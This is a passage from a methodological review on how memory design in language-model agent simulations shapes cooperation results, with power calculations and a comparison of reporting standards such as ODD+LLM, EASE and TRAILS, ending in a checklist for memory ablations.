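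Tewolde and colleagues also ran a small test in which each of the six systems played the prisoner's dilemma with memory windows of two, three and four rounds. The table shows average payoffs, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2.

| What agents saw | Two rounds | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| History with the same partner | 1.85 | 1.77 | 1.85 |
| A new partner's past games | 1.49 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
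| The same, plus the past games of that partner's partners | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.41 |

They conclude that window length makes little difference in play with a fixed partner, which seems right for this narrow range. They also report that shorter windows work better when partners change, but the evidence is weak, because four-round windows did slightly better than three-round ones in both rows and only the two-round results stand out.

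The rankings changed more than the averages. When agents saw the fullest records of new partners, Gemini without reasoning ranked first with two rounds visible (1.89), last with three (1.09) and first again with four (1.80). An effect of memory is unlikely to reverse twice as the window grows one round at a time. Chance seems a better explanation, since partners were random and a defection stays on an agent's record for later partners to see. Tewolde and colleagues say that three repeats may be too few for reliable results in any single combination, so they rely on averages over many combinations.

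Payoffs are also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because an agent can raise its own payoff by exploiting a partner. A study of models' disposition to cooperate should therefore rank them by their moves.

### A minimal crossed design

A small but useful experiment might run four models under each of four memory configurations: a two-round window, a 20-round window, the full transcript, and a running summary always written by the same model. Every agent would play the same scripted opponent, perhaps one that defects twice early on and then plays tit-for-tat, so that changing the model wouldn't change the opponent's strategy. The prompts, payoffs, temperature and reasoning settings would stay the same throughout.

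The number of runs should depend on the interaction, which is harder to estimate than a model's average. For models A and B under memory settings 1 and 2, the interaction can be measured as a difference between differences:

$$D = (Y_{A1} - Y_{A2}) - (Y_{B1} - Y_{B2})$$

Each of the four averages adds its own chance error. If cooperation rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an 80% chance of detecting $D$ at the 5% level requires about

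$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{4\sigma^2}{D^2}$$

runs per cell. With $\sigma$ = 20 points, in line with the noisier results in Liu and colleagues' games, detecting an interaction of 30 points takes 14 runs per cell, or 224 runs for the whole experiment. With only three runs per cell, as in *CoopEval* and the memory-curse experiment, the smallest interaction that a researcher could reliably detect is about 65 points. A study that tests many pairs of models should use a stricter threshold and more runs.

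The statistics should treat each run, not each move, as one observation. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds visible comes from about 3,000 moves in three runs. Treating the moves as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while the variation between runs gives about 9. With the smaller standard error, almost any difference between models would look significant.

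The results should include the average for every cell, the size of the interaction, and its margin of error. Averages over all the memory settings would hide a reversal like the one between Gemma and Llama 4 Scout. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale, since a model that already cooperates 98% of the time can't improve by ten points. Changing the scale doesn't remove a reversal, though.

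If the interaction between model and memory is small and its margin of error is narrow, the researcher can describe one model as more cooperative than another across the memories tested. If the gap between two models changes size but not direction, the ranking holds, but the researcher has to state the memory condition when reporting the size of the gap. If the order reverses, the claim has to specify both the model and the memory.

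## Standards for reporting memory and its ablations

A claim that specifies its memory condition is of little use if other researchers can't rebuild that memory. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several formats for reporting simulations with language-model agents. The simulation card, ODD+LLM and EASE mainly help authors record what they did, while TRAILS helps them test whether their conclusions still hold if they make different choices.

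### A forerunner from 2024

In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) proposed a one-page "simulation card" after comparing two ways of generating a conversation between two characters. In one, a separate agent plays each character and knows only what that character knows. In the other, a single model sees both characters' private goals and writes the whole dialogue. When the characters haggled over second-hand goods, they reached a deal in 30% of conversations between separate agents and 94% of those written by a single model.

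Papers often don't make clear which method they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code for *Generative Agents* to find out how it produced its conversations, and they found that an early version used something close to the single-writer method. The method also matters for memory, because a single writer could let one character's private memories shape what the other says.

The card has fields for what each agent can see, the simulation's purpose and its metrics. But memory appears only as an example under "other features", so an author could complete the card by writing "agents have memory".

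### ODD+LLM

Researchers have used a standard called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) since 2006 to describe simulations whose agents follow fixed rules. Authors can print such rules as equations. A language-model agent instead acts on a prompt that software assembles afresh at each step, and ODD has no place to describe the assembly. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, add five blocks to the standard, covering the agent's architecture, its identity, the model settings, each call to a model, and validation. These are the main fields for memory:

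| Field | What authors must state |
|---|---|
| Working memory | What the agent has in view at each step |
| Long-term memory | The kinds of memory and where the software stores them |
| Retrieval rule | The formula, its constants and how many items it returns |
| Write rule | What enters storage, and when |
| Text format and order | How stored items become text, and where they go in the prompt |
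| History policy | How much of the past the prompt includes, as a number |
| Truncation and summarization | The rule and its constants |
| Token budget | The limit, and what the software drops first |

"Top-ranked memories" is incomplete unless the authors state how many. Filling in a field like this would have required Payne and Alloui-Cros to specify whether their agents' "20 prior moves" meant ten rounds or 20.

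Each model role also needs its own record of the exact version, provider, dates of access and settings such as temperature. A scaffold may use one model to act and others to summarize or to compute embeddings (the numerical representations that retrieval compares). Separate records let readers see when a report hasn't named the embedding model.

When a system calls a model for several purposes, Downes and colleagues require full documentation only for the call that chooses the agent's action. Calls that summarize or reflect can go in a short inventory. This is a weakness for memory studies. When Goyal and Ray swapped notes between two models, Qwen's entire advantage came from writing better notes. A study of memory should therefore document the calls that write memories as fully as the call that chooses the action.

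Filling in these fields takes work. Downes and colleagues reply that authors have already made every choice in their code, and that a configuration file can serve as the record. Their own study needed one such file and a results section, but they haven't measured the burden on anyone else. Their example suggests that the file isn't quite enough. The file sets the memory format to "table" and the memory length to 5, but a reader needs the accompanying notes to learn what the table's columns contain.

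### A memory record for GovSim

The table below applies these fields to GovSim, using the paper's main text and its published prompts. "Not checked" means the answer may be in the technical appendices or the code, which this record doesn't cover.

| Field | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The rules, the date and a list of dated "key memories" | |
| Long-term memory | Facts from the simulation, the agent's notes and its reflections | Storage method: not checked |
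| Write rule | The simulation adds the stock and the agent's last catch; the model adds notes after each discussion, and insights when it reflects | How often it reflects: not checked |
| Retrieval rule | An adapted version of the *Generative Agents* design | Formula, weights and number of memories: not checked |
| Text format and order | A dated list | Order of the list: not checked |
| History policy | A run lasts at most 12 months | How much of it reaches the prompt: not checked |
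| Summarization | The model condenses each discussion into notes | Length limit: not checked |
| Token budget | | Limit and drop order: not checked |
| Acting model | Model names, with temperature zero | Exact versions, which the paper puts in an appendix: not checked |
| Embedding model | | Whether there is one, and which: not checked |
| Code | A public repository | Version used for the results: not checked |
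| Runs | Five per model in each scenario | |

A record should distinguish "not checked" from "cannot be determined", which means that someone searched the appendices and the code and didn't find the answer. Otherwise a reader's incomplete search looks like the authors' omission. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 papers, together with their linked material, and counted the decision points in each, meaning choices that a paper leaves open and that two people rebuilding the study could make differently. They counted 20 in GovSim, but that total covers the whole simulation, and they don't list the points individually.

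The number of memories retrieved may be the most important entry still missing. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues' simulation, an agreed catch limit carries over only as a note. If retrieval returns only a few memories, newer notes could displace an agreement from the second month by the eighth. The lake might then collapse because the scaffold stopped showing the model the agreement, even if the model would have kept to it. Someone who rebuilt GovSim with a different number could get a different survival rate from the same model.

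### Making the configuration file the record

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, go further in using configuration files as documentation. EASE divides a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation. Within the agent, memory is separate from the model, persona and instructions, so a researcher can change the memory alone.

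Their software saves the final configuration, the random seeds and an event log for every run. A study file then links each run to a hypothesis and lists what the researchers varied and what they held fixed. This removes much of the clerical work, at least for researchers willing to build their simulation in that software.

In one of their demonstrations, agents on a simulated social network exchanged posts and reported their beliefs. The experiment crossed two models with two memory designs. The elaborate design summarizes recent events and consolidates them into long-term memory, while the simple one mostly stores observations. The table shows how strongly agents' final beliefs correlated with their neighbours', over five runs per condition.

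| | Elaborate memory | Simple memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.11 | 0.03 |

The elaborate memory raised the correlation for GPT-4o-mini and lowered it for Qwen, so testing only one model would have suggested the wrong direction for the other. In these runs, the prompt also reminded agents of the belief they had last reported. Removing that reminder increased the change in belief at each step from 0.10 to 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini agents with the elaborate memory. Many authors would probably not think to report such a reminder as part of the memory.

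Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit configuration can still be bad, for example if the prompt hints at the result the researcher wants.

A saved configuration also can't keep a commercial model constant, because providers can update models without notice. The network simulation reconstructed an earlier study. When Sarangi and colleagues ran that study's original code, the results differed from the published figures, though the main trends remained. They suggest random variation and provider-side changes as possible causes. ODD+LLM has a field for the provider's build identifier, which would reveal some updates. However, none of the 28 papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed reported one, and the service they used for their own experiment doesn't disclose it.

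Researchers can still report the dated model version and the days they used it. They can also alternate control runs with treated runs, so that an update is likely to affect both about equally. Running a model with downloadable weights on their own machines avoids the problem.

### Recording a choice and testing it

An experiment by Downes and colleagues shows why documentation alone can't establish which design choices matter. They rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents meet in pairs and each agent picks the letter M or Q. Both score points if they match, and eventually the whole group settles on one letter. They ran the game on Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the original model and changed one design choice at a time, with 20 runs per version.

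The published study left only one of these choices open, namely what the software should do with a reply it couldn't read. Changing that rule had no effect because fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable, and 35% of runs settled on M either way. The study did state that the model should predict a player's move as an outside observer. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on M.

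The result therefore depended on a documented choice and not on the undocumented one. A complete record lets others repeat a study, but researchers have to change the recorded choices to find out which ones affect the result. Akata and colleagues left only ten decision points open, the fewest of the 28 papers, but they did not test whether GPT-4 would remain unforgiving with a shorter history.

### TRAILS and the Social Simulation Audit Card

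Ye and colleagues propose TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations) as a way to organize such tests. It lists eight aspects of a simulation's design and five aspects of its presentation that researchers could vary. Memory appears in both lists. The design list includes memory length, retrieval, summarization, forgetting and the frequency of reflection. The presentation list includes showing the same history as a transcript, a data list or a bulleted summary.

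The accompanying Social Simulation Audit Card has five steps:

1. State the claim and what would count as preserving it, such as "model A resumes cooperation sooner than model B".
2. Classify each planned change as either a meaningful condition of the phenomenon or an incidental detail of the software.
3. Before seeing results, fix the changes, the models, the number of runs and the tolerance.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
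5. Limit the claim to the conditions under which it held.

The result is one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim survives every change tested, and the tests are broad and precise enough |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the meaningful conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | An incidental choice substantially changes the conclusion |
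| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise to decide |

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bases the amount of testing required on the kind of claim. For exploratory claims, researchers need to show only that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model. Claims about mechanism, or why something happens, need tests of the agents, memory, interaction rules and environment. Claims meant to guide policy need the most testing. "This town collapsed because its model is vengeful" is a claim about mechanism and should meet a higher standard than "this town collapsed", which only reports an outcome.

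It is difficult to decide which memory conditions are incidental. Ye and colleagues treat the length of the history window as incidental to a claim about echo chambers. For a claim about forgiveness, it is arguably a meaningful condition, since people also remember more or less of the past, and Ma and colleagues varied this among students. Suppose a model forgives a defection with a ten-round window but not with a full transcript. The claim that it forgives would be implementation-sensitive if window length is incidental, and scope-limited if it is meaningful. Authors should classify the change before they run the test, because afterwards they have a reason to prefer "scope-limited", the gentler verdict.

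The taxonomy also lists "full history versus last three turns" as a change of presentation, but cutting the history to three turns removes information, so it should count as a change of design.

The result of an audit based on one round of tests deserves some caution because it can be unstable. In the position paper, GPT-5.2's echo chambers depended significantly on how many posts agents saw, but not on how often agents were active. In the later paper, they depended significantly only on how often agents were active, perhaps because some settings differed.

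### Whether other parts of the prompt matter more

For claims about stable cooperation, Ye and colleagues recommend testing the persona's format and the game's framing before testing how the prompt presents memory. They reason that a persona shapes an agent's strategy, while the presentation of memory affects only how the agent recalls events. Their results fit this advice. When GPT-5.2 played the prisoner's dilemma, the persona's format mattered about 12 times as much as the memory's format.

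In the letter game, when the history was in a different format or order, between 30% and 45% of runs settled on M, close to the original 35%. But with 20 runs per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more, so it could have missed smaller effects.

In a more sensitive test, Downes and colleagues gave the model invented histories and collected 300 replies to each. After two mirror-image histories, the model favoured M over Q by 20 points. Rewriting the history as prose or structured data, or putting the oldest round first, shifted this preference by 14 to 24 points. Addressing the model as the player shifted it by 44 points. Two other versions left the prompt unchanged and still differed from the original by 3 and 6 points, which indicates the size of the noise. The presentation of memory therefore affected individual choices, though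 less than addressing the model as the player did.

More importantly, these tests mostly rearranged the same events, and the effects were often far larger when Liu and colleagues changed the events themselves. The formatting results are a good reason to publish the persona and instructions word for word and keep them identical in every arm, but not to skip memory ablations. If resources allow, researchers should also repeat the ablation with a second persona format, because the effect of memory may depend on the persona, as it did in Hishiki and colleagues' simulation.

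### Adoption

ODD is the usual standard for simulations with rule-based agents, but the papers that propose the simulation card, ODD+LLM, TRAILS and EASE don't report that any journal, conference or laboratory has adopted these proposals, though some may have. Ye and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field had no shared standard for how robust a result must be to support a given kind of claim.

A journal would also want evidence that a standard works. Downes and colleagues say they haven't yet shown that ODD+LLM helps people rebuild a simulation. They propose asking readers to reconstruct a model's prompts from completed records, which would be a direct test.

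### A checklist for memory ablations

None of these proposals sets out in detail what a report of a memory ablation should contain. The following list is based on the problems in the experiments reviewed so far.

- Name the component removed, and say whether it disappeared from storage, from the prompt or from both.
- Say what replaced it: nothing, neutral text, the original events, or older records that moved into the free space.
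- Give the length of the visible history in each arm, and list any facts about the partner that only some arms included.
- Say whether the agent still wrote notes or reasoned before its move.
- If two components could do the same job, remove them together as well as separately.
- Give the number of runs per arm, and calculate uncertainty from runs, not moves.
- Include an untouched control from the same dates.
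- Report every model separately, since an average may describe none of them, as in Zhu and colleagues' gossip game.
- Check that the outcome had room to change.

An ablation can't show that a memory component supports cooperation if agents already defect in every round, because cooperation can't fall any further. A similar problem arose when Sarangi and colleagues tested whether recommended posts make agents more active than posts in date order. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, agents took about 11 whichever posts they saw. When the limit rose to 20, one recommendation system produced 16.9 actions, compared with 15.6 for date order.

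A focused ablation is fairly cheap to run in a simple game. If cooperation rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, each arm needs about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two arms at the 5% significance level. An experiment with a control, a deletion arm and a neutral-text arm on four models would therefore take 192 runs. With two agents playing 20 rounds, that is 7,680 model calls, plus any that write summaries. The letter-game experiment took about 32,000 calls. Testing every combination of its six choices would have taken roughly 256,000, even with only two options for each. Sarangi and colleagues therefore recommend testing specific hypotheses instead of trying all the settings.

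Large simulated towns cost far more per run. Researchers who use them could restart a few saved histories with and without a memory component, as Cahyono did with colluding pairs, or make a weaker claim. Ye and colleagues also suggest listing the untested dimensions so that other groups know where to continue.

### Wording the conclusion

The same experiment can support conclusions of different strengths. These examples use Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent played a copy of itself.

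| What the claim covers | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This agent under this memory | "With 80 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B agents cooperated in 21% of moves." | A full memory record and the variation between runs |
| The effect of a memory setting on this model | "Extending the history window from two rounds to 80 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 92% to 21%." | Arms that differ only in the memory setting |
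| This model across the memory settings tested | "GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less than the other six models at every window from one round to 80." | A crossed design |

Even the last example doesn't justify calling GPT-OSS-20B an uncooperative model, because it cooperated more than Mistral 7B (42% versus 25%) in the traveler's dilemma with two rounds visible. The experiment also varied only the length of the history, so the models might rank differently if agents worked from summaries.

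Papers should state the memory condition in the abstract as well as the methods section, because qualifications easily get lost when other papers cite a result, as happened with Ma and colleagues' experiment with students.
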